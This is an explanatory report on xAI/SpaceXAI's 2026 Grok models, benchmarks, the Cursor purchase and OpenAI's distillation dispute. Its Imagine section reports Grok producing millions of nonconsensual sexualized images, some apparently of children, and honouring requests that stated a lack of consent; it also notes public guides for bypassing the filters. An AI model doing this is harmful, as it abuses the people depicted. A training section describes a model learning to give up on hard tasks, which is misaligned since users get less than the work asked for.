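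How serious the departures look also depends on the headcount used. Fifty people are about 4 percent of 1,200, but the 50 or more in The Information's count all worked on Grok's models, so they were a much larger share of the people doing that work. Some were also harder to replace. Grok 3's training software had depended on about seven people, and losing two or three specialists from a group that small could delay a new model more than losing dozens of people elsewhere. Two competitors, Meta and the AI startup Thinking Machines, hired some of those who left.

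## What was the Grok team to build, and how does Grok compare with its rivals?

The merged Grok and voice team was to build a general model that professionals could rely on, and an app that would finish their work as well as answer their questions. At the February meeting, Musk said the model should help people do their jobs in engineering, law and medicine. The team gave more modest examples in the transcript *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*: answering a legal question, making a slide deck and solving a puzzle. The team also predicted that knowledge workers would produce ten times as much within a few months, but did not explain how to measure this.

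Completing work requires agents as well as a chatbot. On 11 August, the company released a test version of Grok Bot, a product built on agents. Its agents share a cloud computer, sign in to apps and websites, and message each other. By late November, they could also hand over tasks in the workplace chat program Slack and help with recruiting, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

Voice was already a working product in February. xAI had developed its voice model in-house, largely without audio specialists, and outside developers could build voice agents on it. A presenter said that Grok was in more than two million Teslas, but it is unclear how many drivers talked to it. The company has since released three versions of a faster voice model, in April, August and October.

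Nobody at the meeting explained why xAI was merging the two teams. A likely reason is that a voice assistant that carries out tasks needs the same reasoning and tool use as the chatbot, and separate teams would each have had to train those skills.

It is unclear whether Aman Madaan, who became head of the merged team in February, still runs it.

### Expert tutors and public tests

Musk wanted human experts, rather than public tests, to judge Grok's answers. Diego Pasini, who ran the tutors' team, said xAI brought in experts in medicine, finance and law, as well as voice actors and video editors, to work on Grok every day. He complained that many public tests measure stand-ins for intelligence rather than useful work.

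A computer can mark a mathematics problem that has one right answer, but a lawyer can draft a contract clause well in several ways, and it may take another lawyer to notice that a clause will cause trouble later. Public test questions also tend to spread online and can end up in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. A private panel can write new questions whenever it needs them.

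Outsiders can't check the result or compare it with anything. If xAI announced that 90 percent of its lawyers found Grok useful, a law firm choosing a model would not know how hard the questions were, or whether the same lawyers would have preferred a rival's answers. The tutors also work for xAI and help produce the material that Grok learns from. A model trained on one group's preferences will probably please that group more than it pleases other experts. xAI could have avoided much of this by having independent specialists grade unlabeled answers from several companies' models.

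In practice, the company kept using public tests. Its launch posts for two later models, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) and *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), contain long tables of public test scores and no results from the tutors. Models had also taken over some of the work of producing training data. For Grok 4.6, the company had Grok 4.5 rewrite the worked examples that the new model would imitate, then used other automated checks to remove the bad ones.

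In June, Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet service Starlink, replaced Pasini as head of the tutors' team, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). The team still had hundreds of experts at the time.

### From Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.8

Musk told staff in February that Grok 4.20, released later that month, was the small version of a new model, and that medium and large versions would follow. The company had released four more models by the end of September and no others as of 6 December.

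| Model | Planned for | Released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | – | February 2026 | "Small version" |
| Grok 4.3 | – | April 2026 | Probably about 0.5 trillion |
| Grok 4.5 | Mid-June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | Probably 1.5 trillion |
| Grok 4.6 | – | 12 August 2026 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 12 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 | More than Grok 4.6 |
| Grok 4.8 | Late November 2026 | Not yet | 2.5 trillion |
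| Grok 5 | First quarter of 2026 | Not yet | 6 or 10 trillion |

The sizes of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 are inferences. In early June xAI finished training V9-Medium, which had 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model then in use, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). Grok 4.3 was the newest model at the time, so it probably had about 0.5 trillion. xAI planned to release V9-Medium in mid-June but released no model then. Grok 4.5 came out about three weeks later and was probably V9-Medium. It was also the first model the company trained with Cursor, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

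Grok 4.7 was nine days late, apparently because of a mistake in its reinforcement learning. The training penalized long answers too heavily, so the model gave up early on hard tasks and checked its work carelessly, according to *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Developers use such penalties because long answers are slow and expensive, but too large a penalty can teach a model to give up on hard tasks. Suppose a correct answer earns the model one point and it loses 0.02 points for every 1,000 tokens. A hard task takes 40,000 tokens, and the model solves it 60 percent of the time. Trying then earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 points on average, while giving up after 1,000 tokens loses only 0.02, so the model learns to give up. If the penalty is half as large, trying earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, and the model learns to persist. SpaceXAI evidently dealt with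 this problem before the release, because it advertised Grok 4.7 as working longer on difficult tasks and checking its own work more carefully.

Grok 4.8 has taken longer. In mid-September Musk said that the model would finish its first stage of training that week and move on to reinforcement learning. He did not report that it had done so until 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), one reason Musk gave was that engineers had replaced JAX, Google's toolkit for training models, and SGLang, a free program for running them, with their own code in C and C++. They also extensively revised the worked examples that the model imitates before reinforcement learning begins.

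The rewrite may help later, because general-purpose software has to suit many companies' machines, while a company with one very large system can gain speed by writing code for that system alone. But the company then has to find and fix every fault itself.

In mid-November Musk spoke of a quiet release to some Grok Bot users, followed by one or two weeks of polishing. That period had passed by 6 December, but *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026) reports that the model still had no official release date, price or test results, and that the 9 December date circulating on X came from one user's reading of a pale "9" in a teaser image.

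### The delay of Grok 5

Grok 5 was supposed to be a major advance. At an investment conference in November 2025, Musk said it would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4, and would handle text, images, video and audio. He gave it about a 10 percent chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) recounts these plans and what followed.

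xAI intended to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In April, after that date had passed, Musk said that the company was training seven models at once in its newest data center, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5. In August he added that SpaceX planned to train Grok 5 on all the data it had produced in 25 years, in the hope of creating the world's best AI engineer. That would serve the engineering part of the February plan, and it is material that no competitor has.

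On 10 November Musk said Grok 5 might need another two or three months. If that holds, it will appear in January or February 2027, at least nine months late.

Such a model takes so long partly because of its size. If two models use the same share of their parameters for each token, one with 6 trillion parameters needs four times as many calculations per token as one with 1.5 trillion. Developers usually also train larger models on more text. With four times the text, training would take 16 times as many calculations, and a mistake discovered late would waste correspondingly more computation. This may explain why the company kept releasing smaller models in the meantime.

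### Web traffic

Grok had only a small share of chatbot use when Musk reorganized the team. In January 2026, it received 3.4 percent of visits to chatbot websites, compared with about 64 percent for ChatGPT, 21 percent for Google's Gemini and 2.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude. Search Engine Journal attributes these figures to Similarweb's Global AI Tracker.

That was no better than Grok's position ten months earlier. Similarweb's *Free Website Traffic Checker* lists monthly visits to seven chatbot sites in 2025. Grok's site had 1.2 million visits in January and 203 million in March, after the release of Grok 3. The March figure was about 3.5 percent of the seven sites' total. By June, Grok's visits had fallen to 158 million, or 2.3 percent. Grok therefore gained most of its share in one jump, then lost and regained it over much of the following year.

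The market shifted quickly after January, mainly away from ChatGPT. In February ChatGPT had 61.7 percent and Gemini 24.4 percent, while Claude passed 3 percent (AIGazine, 2026). By the spring ChatGPT had fallen to 52.7 percent and Gemini had risen to 27.3 percent (PPC Land, 2026). Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT about the same share in the summer and describes Claude as the fastest-growing chatbot.

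*AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (The Next Web, 2026) reported in July that Grok was also among the sites that gained. Total visits had risen 70 percent in a year, to 9.5 billion a month, so a site needed 70 percent more visits to keep its share.

These figures count only website visits, so they are a poor measure of how many people use each model. They leave out people who use Grok inside X or in a Tesla, as well as companies that build Claude or Gemini into their own software. Grok's lead over Claude in January may therefore be weak evidence that people used Grok more.

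### Test results

Grok did much better in tests than in web traffic, at least for a while. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines the results of nine tests into one index. Grok 4.5 scored 56 on it in July. Five weeks later Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Fable 5. This fast improvement gave some support to Musk's claim in February that xAI was moving quickly.

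By September, public tests also covered the three professions Musk had named. SpaceXAI published these scores with Grok 4.7:

| | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineering (EEBench) | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Legal work (Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark) | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Clinical reasoning (HealthBench Professional) | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
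| Price per million output tokens | $6 | $6 | $20 | $50 |

Grok 4.7 led in engineering and law and came last of the three companies' newest listed models in medicine. Its law score was still below 20 percent, far from Musk's goal of answers that a professional can count on. The legal scores also look unstable. Fable 5 scored 11.3 percent in SpaceXAI's August table, but its successor, Fable 5.1, scored only 6.7 percent in September. A newer model rarely becomes that much worse at legal work, so differences in how the testers ran the models, or in how often the models refused tasks, may explain part of the drop.

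SpaceXAI also chose which rival models to include in its comparisons. Neither table includes a Gemini model, and the September table uses GPT-5.6 Sol although OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra was already available. GPT-6 Astra appears in a separate chart for GDPval, in which models do tasks from the work of lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Fable 5.1 scored 1,735 there, Grok 4.7 scored 1,695 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1,542. The scores use Elo, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two scores predicts how often each side wins. By the usual formula, a judge would prefer Fable 5.1's work to Grok 4.7's about 56 percent of the time, and Grok 4.7's to GPT-6 Astra's about 71 percent of the time.

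Price was Grok's clearest advantage. Grok 4.7 cost less than an eighth as much per token as Fable 5.1. But the saving on a whole task also depends on how many tokens each model uses, and Grok 4.7 used more than Grok 4.6 on the same tasks.

Grok had fallen behind again by November. When a user on X asked whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk answered "Not as good" and called the rival model a masterpiece. Grok 4.8 was not yet available to the public, so Grok 4.7, the newest model that was, was presumably further behind. Later that month, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) stated that Musk had reportedly renamed the engineers' chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete".

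## What did xAI plan for coding, and why did SpaceX buy Cursor?

The coding division was to build the best coding model in the world. Its head, Manuel Kroiss, told the February meeting that coding was one of the company's highest priorities and offered new recruits a million H100 equivalents to train the model on.

Money was one reason. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) calls coding a lucrative market for AI. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, was taking in $200 million a year in April 2025, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. A year later the figure was $2 billion, according to the investor Tunguz, who considered coding a more important market than chatbots, search or image generation.

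Coding also suits AI models because a computer can check much of the work. An agent can run its own program and see whether it fails. This makes reinforcement learning easier for coding than for law or medicine, where an expert often has to judge the answer.

The other reason was xAI's own research. Kroiss believed that a good coding model would help xAI build better models.

### A model that helps train its successor

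Kroiss told staff that he had long been unconvinced by coding models, but that they had recently begun to write decent code. He could now describe a problem to Grok as he would to a colleague who already knew the software. His account implies a loop that works roughly like this:

1. An engineer describes a change to the training software, such as a new way to divide calculations among the chips.
2. Grok finds the relevant files and writes the change.
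3. Grok tests the change and corrects its mistakes. For complex changes, xAI let it run for hours to make sure that the training system still worked.
4. An engineer reviews the code and gives feedback.
5. xAI trains the next Grok with the improved software, and the new model takes over the work.

Kroiss spoke of making engineers ten times as productive. But faster coding shortens only the part of research spent on coding. Suppose an experiment takes 20 days: five to write and debug the code, 12 to run it on the chips and three to study the results. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the five days shrink to half a day and the experiment takes 15.5 days, which makes research only about 29 percent faster.

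Guodong Zhang, who worked on coding with Kroiss, said at the same meeting that the main limit was probably computing power and energy. If so, much of the delay was in the 12 days, which faster coding does not shorten, though Grok could still shorten them by making the training software more efficient.

Nobody at the meeting presented measurements of research speed. To show that Grok speeds up research, xAI would have to measure research results as well as lines of code or hours saved, because engineers can write a lot of code without improving any model. It could randomly assign similar projects to engineers with and without Grok, then compare how long they take to find an improvement that holds up in a full training run. It could also track how much computation a new model needs to reach a fixed test score, and whether that amount falls faster than before.

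There is later evidence that the loop exists. SiliconANGLE reported that Grok 4.5 worked on the training examples for Grok 4.6, which focused on science and programming. In the autumn, a small team of engineers, product managers and designers used AI agents to rewrite part of the company's coding tool in weeks instead of the months they had expected, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). This saved engineers time on a product rather than a model, and the estimate of months is the company's own. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, identifies verification as the growing bottleneck in this kind of work. Kroiss's engineers would face the same problem, since they still had to review what Grok wrote.

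The release dates show no acceleration either. Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came 40 days after that. Grok 4.8 had not appeared after another 76 days. This is weak evidence, because Grok 4.8 is a larger model and the company was replacing much of its training software.

### The best coding model within three months

Musk told the meeting that he expected Grok's coding model to be state of the art in two to three months, or between 10 April and 10 May 2026. He also predicted that xAI would rise in coding as it had in image and video generation.

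In March, Musk told a conference that Grok was behind in coding. He now hoped to catch up by the middle of the year, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. The Next Web reported that xAI staff had told the Financial Times that Grok trailed the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI).

xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two senior executives at Cursor, to help it catch up, and had them report directly to Musk. Zhang and Kroiss left in the same month, so the coding division lost both of its original leaders.

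xAI released its first coding agent, Grok Build, on 14 May, four days after the end of Musk's window. It runs in a terminal, a window in which the user types commands. For a complex task, the user can have Grok Build write a plan first, and then approve it, comment on single steps or rewrite it, according to xAI's *Introducing Grok Build*. At first only subscribers to a $300-a-month plan could use it, as reported by Ticong, in *Elon Musk’s xAI Launches ‘Grok Build,’ a Coding Agent for Developers*. Codex already had 4 million weekly users.

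A stronger model, Grok 4.5, followed on 8 July. Musk called it "an Opus-class model", after Anthropic's Opus family, and the company published a chart in which it beat Opus 4.8 on several tests. But Opus was no longer Anthropic's best family by then, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out, so even Musk's comparison did not put Grok first. Techzine considered the model a clear step in the right direction. Musk's February prediction was wrong, but his later target of mid-2026 was closer to the truth, since Grok 4.5 narrowed the gap without closing it.

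### Programs without source code

Musk also predicted that, perhaps by the end of 2026, people would no longer bother with coding because AI would create the binary directly. A binary is a file of instructions that a processor can carry out. Programmers almost always write source code in a language such as Rust or C++, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary.

Suppose a billing program contains the line "total = price × quantity". The compiler checks that the line obeys the rules of the language, such as requiring both values to be numbers. It breaks the line into small operations that fetch the price, fetch the quantity, multiply them, and store the result. Then it looks for shortcuts. If the quantity is always eight, it can shift the price's binary digits three places to the left, which gives the same answer and may take less time. Finally, it writes instructions for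 a particular type of processor.

Musk argued that AI could produce a much more efficient binary than any compiler. This is plausible for some programs, because a compiler can make only changes that are safe in every case the language allows, while an AI model could also take the program's purpose into account. However, an AI model can get much of that gain by writing better source code, and compiling that code takes little compute.

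Mistakes and deliberate back doors would be much harder to find. Someone reading "total = price × quantity" can see that the programmer forgot the sales tax, but in a binary the same mistake is buried among thousands of instructions with no meaningful names. Programmers would also lose the compiler's checks. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects many programs that would misuse the computer's memory, a common cause of security holes.

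Source code also makes it easier to support several operating systems. SpaceXAI publishes the source code of Grok Build's terminal version and offers binaries for macOS, Linux and Windows. Without shared source code, an AI would have to write and test each version separately, and repeat that work for every fix.

That published code is also evidence against Musk's prediction, because it is ordinary Rust and has to be compiled. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Musk's own coding product still depends on the step he expected to disappear. He hedged with "maybe" and "probably", but the prediction has almost certainly failed.

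### The $60 billion option

On 21 April 2026, SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor that let it choose, later in the year, between buying the company for $60 billion and paying $10 billion for their joint work. Buying Cursor would therefore cost SpaceX only $50 billion more than not buying it. The $60 billion price was 30 times Cursor's annual revenue at the time.

The arrangement let the two companies try working together before SpaceX had to decide whether to buy Cursor, and let SpaceX wait until its shares traded publicly. SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, four days after its IPO, and agreed to pay entirely in shares. By then the share price had risen from $135 at the IPO to more than $200, which valued SpaceX at $2.64 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). The $60 billion price was about 2.3 percent of that valuation, compared with 3.4 percent at the IPO price.

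The purchase closed on 14 August. 凤凰网 reported from SpaceX's accounts that Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue between then and the end of September. That 48-day total works out to about $4.6 billion a year, so SpaceX paid about 13 times Cursor's annualized revenue. The price looks less extreme than it did in April, though Cursor has to pay for much of the computing and many of the models that its customers use.

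### What each company lacked

Tunguz explains the deal by saying that a company needs computing power, models and distribution (a product that already reaches developers) to win in coding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all three. xAI had chips and models but few developers used its tools, while Cursor had the developers but lacked the chips.

Cursor had a good model of its own, Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets others download and adapt. Cursor evidently knew how to improve a coding model, and with SpaceX it could help train a large one from the beginning. The two companies trained Grok 4.5 together on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic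 tasks* (2026).

With Cursor, SpaceX gained a popular product and the records of how people used it. According to Cursor, Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens showing how Cursor users work with code and software tools. This information is hard to find in public code, which mostly consists of finished programs. For example, a developer might ask for a new feature, keep the agent's edits to two files, rewrite its edits to a third and then run the tests. From many such records, a model can learn which work developers accept and how they fix the rest. Without them, xAI would have had to pay tutors to produce something similar.

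In February, Musk expected xAI to reach first place in coding with its own staff and chips. Two months later, SpaceX was offering $60 billion for Cursor, which already had the customers, data and experience.

### OpenAI's models in Cursor

Cursor let customers choose among models from several companies. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, says this neutrality was one reason developers liked Cursor. The neutrality was hard to preserve once a company with its own models owned Cursor.

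On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed to cut off access to its models on 12 November. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for but would not supply future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

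OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Musk made the admission in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, which failed in May. He testified that xAI had "partly" used distillation of OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and argued that AI companies generally do this to one another.

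In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. This is often much cheaper than teaching it the same skills from scratch. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' answers to build competing models, and OpenAI noted that xAI's own terms were similar.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor gave OpenAI a new reason to worry. Cursor's customers used OpenAI's models inside the editor, and Cursor had already used records of its customers' work to train Grok 4.5. If those records included code written by OpenAI's models, training Grok on them would have had much the same effect as distillation, even if nobody had collected the code for that purpose. It is unclear whether Cursor and SpaceXAI removed such code before training.

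OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because Cursor competes with Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and made access to models a competitive tool. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices. This option does not fit well with OpenAI's stated worry, since the models' answers would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned. But OpenAI gave the longest possible notice, which it would have had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to hurt a competitor.

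OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November. On 30 November SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build, the name it already used for its terminal agent. The editor kept the software that had made Cursor's agents popular, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026), and customers could still choose other companies' models.

Two days later, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps OpenAI's models in the renamed editor and makes Astra available to more developers and businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). The agreement also includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their answers, and OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s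 Grok Build*. OpenAI did not explain what the protections are. Still, they suggest that its worry about distillation was at least partly genuine, because OpenAI came back after obtaining them even though Codex and Cursor still competed.

### Independent coding results

Artificial Analysis tests coding agents on 322 tasks in three groups. Agents have to change existing software, carry out long jobs in a terminal and answer technical questions about code. As Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* explains, each agent tries every task three times, and the overall index is the average of its scores on the three groups. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Grok Build* gives these results from late November 2026:

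| | Claude Code with Fable 5.2 | Grok Build with Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 58 | 42 |
| Changing software | 49 | 30 |
| Terminal work | 64 | 32 |
| Questions about code | 62 | 63 |
| Cost per task | $15.47 | $15.35 |
| Time per task | 53 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Tokens per task | 9.75 million | 17.1 million |

Grok matched Claude at answering questions about code but scored half as high on terminal work. SpaceXAI's own figures from September, which Cursor reproduces in a table, show the same weakness. Grok 4.7 scored 71 percent on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. But on an earlier version of the terminal test, it scored 37.6 percent to Fable 5.1's 57.9.

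Grok cost only 12 cents less per task here despite its low price per token, partly because it used so many more tokens. Customers could also run Claude for much less than the cost in the table. With Fable 5.2 at a lower effort setting, Claude Code again scored 58, at $7.51 per task. At the lowest setting, it scored 48, six points more than Grok, at $2.49 per task, less than a sixth of Grok's cost.

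Grok 4.5 scored 64 on the index in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *CodexとGrok Build*. Grok 4.6 scored 47 on the next version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok BuildとOpencode*, but the tests had changed, so the drop doesn't mean that Grok became worse at coding. On that same version, though, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 54 with a different agent, Opencode.

The gap between Grok Build and Claude Code seems to come mostly from the model. Artificial Analysis also ran two other models in both tools. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 39 in Claude Code and 35 in Grok Build, while GPT-6 Luna scored 22 in Claude Code and 25 in Grok Build. Those differences are small and favor different tools, whereas Grok 4.7 scored 16 points below Fable 5.2. These tests used the Grok Build terminal agent that xAI released in May, not Cursor, which took the name on 30 November.

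## How much was Imagine used, and for what?

xAI said people were using Imagine to make about 200 million images and nearly 50 million videos a day in February 2026. Outsiders can't verify those numbers and know little about what most of the images showed. The best evidence covers only the images that Grok's account posted publicly on X. Roughly half of those posted around the start of January were sexualized.

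### How a diffusion model makes pictures and videos

Imagine uses diffusion, a common method of generating images. To train a diffusion model, developers take a very large number of captioned pictures, add random noise to them, and have the model predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise. The model estimates what doesn't belong in a picture that fits the user's request, the software removes some of it, and the two steps repeat, often a few dozen times. Rough shapes appear first and details later. To edit a photograph, the software also gives the model the original, so it can keep a person's face and change the clothes.

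Generating a video takes far more computing than generating an image because the model has to work on all the frames together, or objects would change shape from one moment to the next. A six-second clip at 24 frames a second has 144 frames. If the software compresses every four frames into one, the model handles 36 times as much data as for a single image. Many models also compare every patch of the picture with every other patch across all frames, which takes about 1,300 times (36 × 36) as much computing as it does for one image. These figures are illustrative, and developers use many shortcuts. Even if a video takes only 36 times as much computing as an image, 50 million videos would take nine times as much as 200 million images.

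### Built in six months

Grok had generated images since August 2024, but the Imagine team started almost from scratch with only a few people, according to the transcript *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*. In late January 2026, the team released Imagine v1, which a presenter said had topped many leaderboards. The team changed the product several times a day and updated the model every other week.

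xAI also put Imagine inside X. A user could press and hold any image in the X app, then edit it or turn it into a video. This must have helped Imagine grow, since X's users didn't have to find a new app. It also gave them a way to edit hundreds of millions of other people's photographs.

### 200 million images a day

The daily figure for images, 200 million, is the team's 30-day total of 6 billion divided by 30. The 1 billion that staff cited for Google's Nano Banana works out to about 33 million a day.

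Both figures count images rather than people or requests. If Imagine made four images for each request and Nano Banana made one, the sixfold lead would shrink to 1.5 billion requests against 1 billion. The presenters didn't say how many people used Imagine, whether the total included edits and discarded drafts, or whether 50 million videos was typical for a day. Imagine was still partly free at the time. By 19 March, xAI had limited it to paying subscribers on Grok's website and app, and it is unclear how far use fell.

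A presenter also said that Imagine was producing more videos than every other provider combined, "to the best of our knowledge", and Musk thought the same was true of images and videos together. Nobody outside the companies can check this. It would take counts from Google, OpenAI, Midjourney, several Chinese companies and many smaller ones, all for the same month and by the same definition, plus an estimate for people who run free models on their own computers. Staff gave a figure for only one rival product, Google's Nano Banana. If that figure was recent, Imagine may well have made more images than Nano Banana, but that doesn't show it made more than all other providers combined.

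### The flood of sexualized images

In late December 2025, many X users began replying to photographs of women and children by asking Grok to undress them, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok's account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

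For that New York Times article, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to pick out images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample from an estimated 4.6 million images. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini model to describe each image and checked 100 of them by hand.

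| Estimate | Period | Images examined | Share sexualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | At least 41%, counting only women |
| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | 20,000 | 65%, counting men, women and children |
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The first two shares work out to 1.8 million and 3 million sexualized images when applied to all the images Grok posted in each period. The estimates differ partly because CCDH used a broad definition that included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The researcher Genevieve Oh put the share even higher, at 85 percent, according to TechSpot. In all four estimates, sexualized images made up a large part of what Grok was posting.

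These figures can't show how many of the people pictured had consented. CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out, so its total would include Musk's joke about himself. But Bouchaud found indirect evidence that most had not consented. Of the replies that called on Grok, 97.5 percent were to someone else's post, though not all of them requested images. Only 6 percent of the images showed public figures. In several cases a teenager had asked Grok for something harmless, such as a picture of herself as a ballerina, and Grok then followed other users' instructions to put her in a bikini or a sexual pose.

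CCDH identified 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated about 23,000 in total. Because the sample contained so few cases, the plausible range from chance alone is about 19,000 to 28,000, and the reviewers may also have misjudged some ages. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates this finding as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The 23,000 figure is a central estimate, and some of the swimwear images may not have met the legal definition. Bouchaud found fewer, 30 images of very young-looking women and girls in minimal clothing among 20,000, but most of the period studied came before the surge.

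### How far the figures overlap

The images that researchers studied were a tiny part of Imagine's output. CCDH's 4.6 million images over 11 days average about 420,000 a day, or roughly one for every 500 in the daily figure that staff gave in February. The dates also hardly overlap. A 30-day count ending at the meeting would start on 11 January, after the worst of the flood on X. If the company's count ended a week or two earlier, it would include some of the flood, but that would still be only a few million of the 6 billion images.

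So the scandal on X can't explain the 6 billion. We also can't conclude that 65 percent of it was sexual, because people who make pictures in private may want different things from people who reply to strangers' photographs.

Some evidence suggests that private use included worse material. AI Forensics examined about 800 recovered items made on Grok's website and app, and judged that almost 10 percent showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material online, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Nobody outside xAI has had a random sample of private images, so these findings don't show how common such images were. xAI could have given independent reviewers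 a sample, or at least published how many requests its filters blocked.

### What xAI restricted

On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Grok would also stop generating images of real people in bikinis in places where such images are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

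The new rules had gaps. The account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website also kept making sexual images in private, as Conger and colleagues reported a week later. X was slow to remove old images too. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still online, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*.

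In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website, and guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)). In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. Such requests should be among the easiest to refuse because they openly mention the lack of consent, whereas a filter has trouble recognizing every way of describing revealing clothes.

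### Investigations, lawsuits and penalties

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January, for between five days and about three weeks. They lifted the blocks after X or xAI promised or introduced safeguards. Other authorities opened investigations, most of which have moved slowly.

| Authority | First step | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Investigation opened 12 January | In October, began deciding whether X had broken the law |
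| European Commission | Investigation announced 26 January | Undecided on 3 December |
| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices on 3 February | Continuing in April, when Musk did not attend a hearing |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Investigation opened in February | Unclear |
| California's attorney general | Investigation announced 14 January | Unclear |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | – | Found in June that Grok had violated privacy law |

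Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, and the European Commission up to 6 percent. Neither is known to have fined X over these images. Ofcom narrowed its investigation in October after X changed its systems to keep pornography from users who had not verified their age. The remaining investigation concerns how X handles illegal content and complaints.

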